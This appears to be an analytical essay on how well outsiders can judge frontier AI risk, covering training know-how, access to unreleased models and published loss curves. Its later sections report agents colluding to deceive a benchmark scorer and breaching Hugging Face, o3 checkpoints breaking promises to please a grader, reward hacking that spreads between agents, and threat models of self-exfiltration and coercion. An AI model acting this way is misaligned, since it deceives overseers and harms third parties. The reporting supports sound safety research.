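An experienced researcher may have learned to distrust such forecasts without being able to say why. Now that the reasons are in print, an outsider can check whether a company's forecast has either weakness. Forecasting in public is also possible. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the project published a forecast of a model's final loss before training it. The forecast, based on test models that needed 300 times less computing power, came within 0.2%. That model was still small, with about a quarter of the computation that Lockwood gives for OPT in 2022. Predicting loss is also easier than predicting ability. Marin's smaller models scored close to random guessing on benchmarks even while the probability they gave to correct answers rose smoothly.

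**Real changes and measurement errors.** One version of Marin's model did well on most tests but scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team became suspicious when a different question format gave a much more reasonable score, and found that test questions had leaked into the training data. Leaks normally raise scores, but the leaked questions were in a different format from the standard test, and the model had become worse at handling the standard format. An assessor who saw only the first score would have underestimated the model. The same error in a test of dangerous abilities could make a model look safer than it is. Outsiders with access to the training data could have found the problem by searching the data and trying a second question format, if they had been suspicious enough to look.

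Open records therefore cover much of what trainers know, though teams write much of it down only after something has gone wrong. The records also leave out some conversations. Marin, for example, thanks six people by name for advice on loss spikes, and many others who advised it privately.

### Designing weapons without testing them

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that documents are not enough to pass on technical knowledge. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the University of Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi summarised their study of how weapons designers learn their work. They recount that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent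 it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on the bomb. Much of the Soviet delay came from the difficulty of producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the delay cannot be attributed to missing know-how alone.

The interviews with American designers are more directly relevant to risk assessment. The designers used simulation programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that they still needed human judgment. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if these people died without training successors. They acknowledged that someone willing to take shortcuts might still build a crude device fairly quickly.

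Judgment became more important after the United States stopped nuclear tests. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson recalls senior managers explaining that the reliability of the stockpile ultimately rests on the scientists' expert judgment. This reliance on judgment is probably the best precedent for deferring to insiders about AI risk. Nobody wants to cause an AI catastrophe or a nuclear explosion to check a prediction, and a few practitioners may be the only people able to say what would happen.

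The precedent has a weakness, though, because experienced designers can disagree. At the end of the Cold War, designers at the Livermore laboratory reviewed a warhead from their rivals at Los Alamos and concluded that it was unsafe. Washington Monthly reports that they were wrong. Both groups had long experience of the same craft, so an official could not have settled the matter by deferring to experience. The article adds that rivalry made it easier for outsiders to learn about each laboratory's failings. Engineers at one AI company could in principle review another's model in the same way, unless competition made the companies unwilling to allow it.

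### Knowing how to build and knowing how to judge

Most of this evidence concerns building things. Collins heard of two people who tried and failed to learn to build the laser from someone who had all the details but had never built one. An AI assessor has a different job, and someone who could not stabilise a training run may still be able to tell whether the company tested the finished model properly. *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, by Collins and Evans, links the need for somatic knowledge to building or handling experimental equipment, which reviewers can often leave to others.

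Collins and his colleague Robert Evans describe an alternative to hands-on skill that they call *interactional expertise*, which is enough fluency in a field's language to follow its arguments and ask good questions without being able to do the work. People acquire it through long conversation with practitioners. Collins spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves and then tested his own expertise. He and a specialist answered the same technical questions in writing, and other physicists in the field could not reliably tell which answers were his.

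In his laser study, Collins, though a sociologist, knew enough to question scientists in technical detail, and they admitted that they answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything more. One laboratory also showed him apparatus that it had hidden from a visiting scientist, presumably because Collins was not a competitor. An AI company might likewise show an independent evaluator things it would hide from a competitor's engineer.

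With this sort of expertise, an evaluator could ask why a team ignored a spike, which forecasts had failed, or whether anyone had tried a second question format. Evaluators have to spend time with people who do the work to gain it, because reading alone is not enough, and the company has to allow that contact. METR's interviews with Anthropic researchers in 2026 are one attempt at this. Testing a model also takes practice, but evaluators can get that practice by using models, without training one.

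One objection is that fluency covers only what practitioners already talk about. They won't yet have discussed a new danger, and perhaps only someone used to handling models will sense that something is wrong. Collins records a similar case, in which a scientist at the Canadian laboratory looked at another group's laser and saw that its success depended on a property of the transformer that people then thought insignificant. The scientist said that only previous experience had let him see it.

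The objection is right that the first person to see an unfamiliar kind of failure in a new model will probably work for the company that trained it. But once the scientist had named the transformer, other people could test whether he was right. Other people can also test an engineer's report that a model is behaving strangely. This is a good reason to require companies to report such observations promptly, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone how serious the observations are.

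People also learn best from practice when mistakes show up quickly. A training team finds out within days whether its fix for a loss spike has worked, but nobody has had such feedback about AI catastrophes. Marin had practised training models, yet its experience with a smaller one made it overconfident about a larger one. Experience may be an even poorer guide to a danger that no one has encountered.

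### How fast the know-how spreads

An experiment by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han provides some evidence on how quickly training know-how reaches outsiders. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), they trained small models using different combinations of public model recipes and public training text from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest scale, better data let a model reach the same score with 12.0 times less computation, and better model designs with 3.7 times less. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the computation needed by a factor of roughly 44.

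Anyone could have had those gains, since every ingredient was public. A lot of pretraining know-how has therefore reached people outside the leading companies, much of it in files they can download. The experiment does not measure what the companies still keep to themselves. If data matters as much as the experiment suggests, the single sentence about training data in Astra's system card leaves out one of the most valuable parts of the recipe. That part is relational knowledge, which OpenAI could disclose if it chose.

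The small scale of Patel and Han's experiments limits what they can conclude. They used at most 10^19 arithmetic operations per model, a ten-thousandth of the computation in Marin's forecast run. They warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They also think that improvements in model design have mainly made large runs possible, by preventing breakdowns that are rare in small runs. Their figure of 3.7 therefore probably understates the value of knowing how to keep a large run stable, which is the know-how that papers are most likely to omit. They did not study reinforcement learning or test how well synthetic data (text produced by other models) can extend a training set.

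Open-weight models offer a rougher check, at larger scale, on how fast know-how spreads. The best ones are Chinese, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the record on Epoch AI's index by about four months. That lag could understate how long know-how takes to spread, because a developer can train a model on a rival model's answers and reproduce its abilities without learning how the rival achieved them. It could also overstate the time if a shortage of chips held the developer back. Frontier companies' unreleased models are further ahead still.

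People also carry know-how between organisations, so an outside group with good contacts can learn in a conversation what might otherwise take months of failed runs. Marin's advisers included Alec Radford, who was lead author on OpenAI's papers about its first GPT models. Marin's method for skipping bad updates began with a tip from Luca Soldaini and followed code from OLMo, another fully open project.

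Experience with the largest training runs is harder to pass on than any recipe, because someone has to pay for the run. Google supplied the computing power for Marin, and other outsiders who want that experience will also need a company or government to lend them machines.

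## Access to models that have not been released

Knowledge of how to train models spreads as people publish, visit one another and change jobs, but a finished model stays on its developer's servers until the developer lets others use it. The developer's staff can therefore test a model that the public cannot use and may not know exists. If only its developer can examine the most dangerous model, outsiders may be assessing the wrong one.

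### Why the newest model may stay inside a company

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it was not selling. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that the company restricted access to a consortium of technology companies under an initiative called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted defenders to strengthen existing code first. According to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, those with access included 12 founding organisations and about 40 operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic later extended the programme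 to roughly 150 more.

Outsiders could read the model's scores, but only Anthropic and its partners could test it. WaveSpeed quotes scores from the system card, including 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, compared with 42.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

In December 2026 GeekRadar reported, in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. OpenAI's papers include a proof of the main result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can confirm the result without access to the model. But they can't learn from the proof what else the model can do, and nobody can prove in Lean that a model is safe to use.

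Companies also have commercial reasons to hold models back. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that a model able to speed up AI research is worth more to its owner if competitors cannot use it. This incentive grows as models get better at research.

More often, the company releases the model to the public after a delay. AI Frontiers reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal use before release. Some of this delay is desirable because the company uses it for safety testing and refinement. Anthropic released a model of Mythos Preview's class only nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. That model, Claude Fable 5, is the public configuration of Mythos Preview's successor.

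Even after release, safeguards can keep outsiders from seeing everything a model can do. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains that Fable 5.1's safeguards may pass a high-risk request to one of Anthropic's Opus models instead of refusing it. An outsider who tests Fable 5.1 on dangerous biology may therefore record a refusal or another model's answer and learn little about Fable's own ability. To measure that ability, the outsider needs a version without the safeguards, which only Anthropic can supply.

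Price and usage limits can have a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator wants 10,000 test runs, with the model writing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in each. Fable 5.1's listed price is $50 per million tokens written, so the output alone would cost $50,000. At the $125 per million that Anthropic's partners paid for Mythos Preview, it would cost $125,000. Anthropic could run the same test for the cost of its own computing. A funder can cover this cost for an outside evaluator but cannot buy access to a model that its owner will not share.

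### What a delay hides

Since September 2024, the highest score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by about 14 points a year. If outsiders can only use models that are some months old, those models trail the newest ones by roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the lag. A three-month lag means a gap of 14 × 3/12 = 3.5 points. If progress were twice as fast, the same lag would mean a gap of 7 points.

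| Lag | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 7 |
| 6 months | 7 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 twelve weeks later. An outsider whose access lagged by three months would have been judging the second model by studying the first. A gap of 7 points is slightly smaller than the difference between GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which came out six months after GPT-5.2 Pro.

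The index is too imprecise to put much weight on the 3.5 points of progress that outsiders miss during a three-month lag. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a score of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so the uncertainty about one model is about as large as that progress. But measurement error can make a score too high or too low, while a lag nearly always leads outsiders to underestimate the best existing model.

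The difference is more likely to change a judgment of risk when models are close to some dangerous ability. Suppose models can run a certain kind of attack unaided once they score 170, and the best public model scores 165. If public models lag internal ones by three months and scores rise 14 points a year, the best internal model would score about 168.5, probably below the threshold but too close to be sure. At 28 points a year, it would score 172 and could already run the attack. If the threshold were 190, neither estimate would give an official much reason to act today. The threshold is invented, since the index was not designed to measure danger, but the same reasoning applies to any ability an assessor is watching for.

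An overall score can also hide a large jump in a single ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026 and Astra eight weeks later. The frontier's overall score usually rises by about 2 points in that time. Yet Astra, unlike Sol, reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. An official who examined Sol in late August and expected OpenAI's next model to be similar would have missed the most important change.

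Outsiders can partly correct for the lag between internal and public models by extrapolating the public trend. This works as long as progress inside the companies continues at the same pace. If it speeds up, staff will see that first, and outsiders will underestimate the unreleased models.

### Dangers that exist before release

A delay matters more if a model can do harm before its public release, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that powerful AI can. Crash tests protect people well enough if they take place before a car goes on sale, because a car in the factory endangers almost nobody outside. But the paper describes three dangers from AI that a test just before release does little or nothing to prevent.

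**Theft.** Someone could steal the model's weights, or the methods needed to build a similar model, and use them to do harm. Unreleased models are especially attractive to a state that wants to overtake the leading companies, since a model stolen after release is already months old. AI Frontiers lists some less serious breaches. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. METR notes that a company can end the other two dangers by no longer using a model, but that the risk of theft remains as long as the company keeps the weights.

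Employees may have access to a more capable model than anyone else, with fewer safeguards, and one of them could misuse it for ideological or personal ends. METR adds that society probably does not want a few people deciding in secret how to use such a system. This concern applies to legitimate managers as much as to rogue employees.

A company could lose control of an AI agent it uses internally, which may have access to the company's code and computers. If the agent pursues goals that nobody intended, it could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside machines, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. METR warns that this could happen even during training.

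The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 was a mild example of the third danger. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity benchmark. The public first heard about this failure inside OpenAI from the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

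These dangers support the claim that outsiders are missing important evidence, but only some of that evidence is about the model. The risk of theft depends on how valuable the model is and how well the company protects it. The risk of staff misuse depends on who can use the model and whether anybody reviews what they do with it. The risk of loss of control depends on how the model tends to behave and what permissions the company has given it. Someone who received Astra's weights but no information about OpenAI's security or internal monitoring still couldn't answer most of these questions.

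METR recommends that companies forecast what their next models will be able to do, test each model for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely, and disclose what they find. It accepts that companies need not share everything, because transparency can sometimes weaken security.

### A finding that needed internal checkpoints

Some facts about a model can be observed only while a company is developing it. During reinforcement learning, a model might learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what its grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

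In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) examined whether OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to follow its grader as training went on. They used four checkpoints from a single o3 training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

They changed what the model believed. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, describing a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on these documents and another on documents that reversed the two preferences, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy used whichever marks it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's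 preferences over the leadership's. They did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise the test.

The researchers used three harmless choices of coding style, so that no answer would be better than another. They also set up conflicts among four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions required 36 trained copies of each checkpoint. The researchers measured each conflict by a gap in log-odds:

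Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, rival prefers the opposite) − logit R(rival prefers f, grader prefers the opposite)

R is the share of programs that show style f, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive Δ means the model follows the grader more than the rival. The logarithmic scale lets the researchers compare a style that is already very common with one that is rare.

The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever rival the grader faced. The gap between the two sides changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The gap in favour of the grader clearly grew on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

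The team then moved from quotation marks to a test with higher stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, while the documents for the other copy swapped these preferences.

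| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high under one belief as under the other. The late checkpoint's odds were about 68 times as high. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, produced the same pattern.

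These percentages are evidence of what reinforcement learning does to a model when nobody counteracts it. They do not describe the released version of o3, because OpenAI applied safety training to that version and not to these checkpoints. A late checkpoint could look honest in a test because it predicts that the grader will reward honesty, then behave differently when it predicts that the grader will reward something else. An assessor who saw only the honest behaviour would be too confident that the model is honest.

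No outsider could have made this comparison with the public version of o3, which comes from the end of training. Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. On one of the coding styles, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat. Outsiders can therefore measure this tendency in any model they can retrain, but they need the developer's checkpoints to see how it grew.

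The work also did not depend on judgment that only OpenAI's staff have. Once OpenAI shared the checkpoints, people from Apollo Research could help design the experiment and interpret the results. But OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, 15 months before the paper appeared. The finding could still inform judgments about later models, but it came far too late for any decision about o3.

### What outsiders have found with released models

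Outsiders have made findings of comparable importance using only what a customer can buy. In December 2026, Gray Swan, the firm that attacked Astra with hidden instructions, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker includes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the job. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

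OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These estimates are rough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences among the lowest rates mean little. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in their goodwill.

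An employee of one company would find it hard to compare its models with other companies' models from internal evidence. OpenAI's staff know much more about Astra than Gray Swan does, but they have no special access to Gemini or Grok. An independent firm can run every company's models through the same test and produce the comparison that a buyer or regulator needs when choosing among them.

Outsiders can also correct a measurement that insiders have accepted. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 frontier models at cybersecurity tasks. In the baseline condition, 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic reported near-perfect pass rates for Claude Opus 4.6 on a benchmark of this kind without auditing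 them for cheating. An assessor who relies on uncorrected scores will overestimate how good a model is at hacking and miss that it breaks rules.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on groups of agents, with 20,111 agents in total. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a problem they could not solve. An honest agent either submitted correct code and failed the test or reported the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

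When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another test, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who were then shown them went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

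Vaid's study used released models with fixed weights, so the change in behaviour came entirely from what the agents could see. A company that tested each agent separately could conclude that cheating was rare, then find a lot of it once the agents worked as a team. OpenAI's agents had also been sharing messages before the Hugging Face breach, but Vaid's experiments do not establish that cheating spread among them in the same way.

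The study has limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which scores 5 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's index. The models also behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although Gray Swan had caught it cheating occasionally in other situations. Vaid therefore found a tendency of some models in some settings, and other researchers can look for it in any commercially available model.

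### Which questions a released model can answer

If the worry is that members of the public will misuse a model, the released version is the right one to study. Criminals have to use that version, with its safeguards, unless they have stolen the model. An outsider who breaks those safeguards has measured the actual danger and does not need to know what the model could do without them.

Released models are also good enough for finding general patterns that are likely to persist in the next generation, such as the spread of cheating within a team. They give a minimum estimate of what the best internal model can do, because a company's new models are rarely less capable than its old ones. They are much less reliable for ruling out a danger. If no public model can carry out some attack, an official can conclude little about a model that OpenAI finished last month, especially if the public models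 came close.

For dangers that arise inside a company, the model that matters is newer than the ones it has released. A released model might behave better or worse than the newer one. In Gray Swan's figures, two Google models differed by more than 50 percentage points, so it is unsafe to generalise from one model to another even within a single company.

### Borrowing a model

Under the transfer test, the advantage of having an unreleased model looks easy to remove, because a company can lend the model by letting an assessor send requests to its servers. Anthropic and Amazon lent Mythos Preview this way. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that the service offered the model only to organisations on an approved list. Adding an independent evaluator to such a list requires a decision but no new technology. Lending also avoids the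 main objection to releasing a dangerous model early, because the public still can't use it.

Only a model's owner can give others access before release, and the owner decides who gets the model, which version they get and for how long. Amazon and Anthropic gave priority to companies and open-source maintainers whose software many people depend on. That was a sensible way to choose who should repair flaws first, but not who should judge the risk, because an organisation could be excellent at assessing models and still have no claim to priority.

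If an outside evaluator has access to a model for two weeks and the company then trains it further, the evaluator's results describe a version the company no longer uses. Staff can test each new checkpoint as it appears, but an outsider would need continuing access to do the same. Even then, the outsider would need the company's logs and security records to assess the dangers of internal use.

For unreleased models, step 3 of the argument for deference holds only while their owners refuse to give outsiders access. An owner may have good reasons to refuse, such as the risk that someone malicious will get into an outsider's account. Those reasons justify care in choosing who gets access, but they don't come close to showing that nobody else could understand the model.

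A foreign regulator that wants to borrow a model like Mythos 5 could need permission from both the company and the US government. According to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government approved and export controls were lifted. Some foreign testers do get access to frontier models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reported in August 2026 that British safety evaluators who did not work for either company had caught agents powered by both companies' models taking unauthorised actions online.

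## Internal measurements of progress

Access to a model lets an outside evaluator study that one model. The developer's staff also know how it compares with the previous model and the one still in training, so they can see whether progress is speeding up. Before November 2026, outsiders had to infer the pace mostly from the scores of released models. OpenAI published part of its internal record that month and Anthropic did the same in December, so outsiders can now compare their earlier inferences with what staff could see.

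### Why the pace matters

Suppose a dangerous ability will appear once models score 20 points higher on the Epoch index than they do today. At 14 points a year, that would take about 17 months, or less than nine if the pace doubled. A law that needs a year to come into force would take effect in time in the first case but too late in the second. Testing today's models would not show which case applies, because the models are the same in both.

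Acceleration may also compound, since better AI can speed up the research that produces the next AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress. METR estimates that the pace has doubled at Anthropic. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because researchers find ways to get more out of it. If each normally supplies half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, discoveries have to contribute three times as much as before for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).

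Discoveries in turn require both labour and experiments. Cotra's simple model weights the two equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times as much at first, and more later, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but it illustrates how a modest change in a trend could reflect a huge change in how a company works.

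Staff can watch for such a change in the loss and benchmark scores of unreleased models. They also know what resources go into the research. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) reads one such figure off a chart that OpenAI published. By mid-August, OpenAI researchers near the top of the range were each using about $7,500 worth of AI output a day, roughly double the amount five weeks earlier. Unlike loss, this spending measures effort rather than results, and a company can spend more without learning more.

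### What the loss figures mean

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score: take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average the results. For a text of n tokens,

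L = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. Researchers call L the log-perplexity or the cross-entropy loss. For a model that has had only its first stage of training, it is the pretraining loss.

A model might give the three tokens in a line of code, "x", "=" and "0", probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25.

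| Token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| = | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Average | | 0.77 |

A perfect predictor would score zero. A model that gave every correct token a probability of about 46% would score 0.77, since e^(−0.77) is about 0.46.

OpenAI's figures fall within a narrow range. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (a typical probability of 37%) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (40%). A model at about 0.76 (47%) began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 (about 50%).

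That expectation is based on a short record. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### How the trend became public

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a chart showing the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. The chart ran up to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI had measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki wrote that competitors would now have a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wanted companies to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and to stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to go further.

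METR published its analysis two days later. Cotra and Denain and their colleague fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. The lines met in February 2026. Before then the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. February was about nine months before OpenAI published, so outsiders were missing most of the following change:

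| | At the earlier rate | At the later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fall over nine months | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| Loss after nine months, starting from 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Rise in the probability of a typical 100-token passage | 5-fold | 120,000-fold |
| Time to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 | 2.7 years | under 5 months |

The third row looks extreme because small gains on each token multiply over a passage. The last row matters more to a government because, if OpenAI is right about the abilities that appear near 0.70, a model at 0.76 could be anywhere from a few months to nearly three years away from them, depending on which slope continues.

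METR's "seven times faster" estimate depends on how one draws the lines, however, because loss did not fall steadily from 2022 to 2025. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A single line through the whole period averages a steep drop and a long plateau. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, and even the low end is a large change.

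Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, and Anthropic did so on December 4. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, says the loss curve starts with the first Claude and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

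The two curves don't show which company is ahead, because each company tests its models on its own text, and some text is easier to predict. Their slopes are more informative. Techkoll reports that METR, after seeing Anthropic's curve, judged that Anthropic's loss also seemed to be falling faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

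### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

The chart shows each model's loss and date, but not what caused the change. People have offered three main explanations.

**AI is doing more of the research.** By 2026, models could write code, run experiments and propose improvements to training. If that help caused the loss to fall faster, better models should keep it falling quickly or speed it up further. Other companies with good models should also benefit, and the change in Anthropic's curve is weak evidence that they do.

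**Several years of human research arrived at once.** gw (2026) pieced together this explanation from public information in *gw's Shortform*, also on LessWrong. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Industry observers widely believed that OpenAI had spent the previous two years failing to scale up its pretraining. If OpenAI then solved that problem, it could apply its accumulated research and use computing power that earlier runs had left idle. gw estimated that five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders think the largest runs take three or four months, so there was time for another run, perhaps partly overlapping with the first.

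gw considers this the explanation to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. It accounts well for the plateau, which AI-driven research does not explain, and for Anthropic's steadier curve, since Anthropic had no comparable backlog to clear. It does less to explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. It also implies that OpenAI's loss should level off once the backlog runs out. A few more models should help separate the two explanations, although both could be partly right if AI helped OpenAI's researchers finish work they had begun years earlier.

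Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. One possible source is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 90. If the old tokenizer divides the passage into 100 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token. If the new one divides it into 95 longer tokens and the model predicts the whole passage equally well, the loss is 0.95 per token, so the model looks worse even though its ability hasn't changed.

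An error of that size would equal about two years of the earlier decline, so it could hide real progress before 2026. Correcting for it would raise the old rate from 0.022 to almost 0.04 a year and lower METR's ratio from about seven to about four. But OpenAI switched tokenizers in 2024, so unless it switched again, the error can't explain why the loss began falling so quickly in 2026.

Another possible source of error is the test text, which was all code and which OpenAI acknowledges was small in amount. If newer models were trained on more code, they could have improved at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov checked how much this matters using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each model's loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, correcting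 for differences between tokenizers. The three losses correlated strongly, so testing on code probably doesn't distort the results much. However, the correlation was sometimes weaker between individual collections of text, and OpenAI used only one.

Mowshowitz doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact, and the evidence supports his doubt. Measurement problems could exaggerate the bend, but they do not readily explain a fall from around 0.90 to below 0.80.

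Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against the computing power used to train each model, which would help show whether OpenAI built better models mainly by running larger training jobs or by finding better methods. 机器之心 quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each needed fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and that people tend to overestimate the figure. This suggests that Anthropic's progress did not depend on enormous training runs, but it doesn't help explain OpenAI's.

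### Why the capability indices did not bend

If OpenAI's models suddenly became much better at prediction, one might expect their benchmark scores to rise faster too. Techkoll reports that METR found no break at that time in either the Epoch index or METR's own capability index. Three METR researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain this in a research note on December 5.

Their idea is that models differ in how well they use a long answer, as well as in how well they predict text. A model that reasons step by step can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Benchmarks reward this, and both indices let models write at length. Loss does not reflect it at all, because it records only how well a model predicts the next token of a text that someone else wrote. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's article, gives the loss of several older OpenAI models with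 their scores on Anthropic's version of the index:

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
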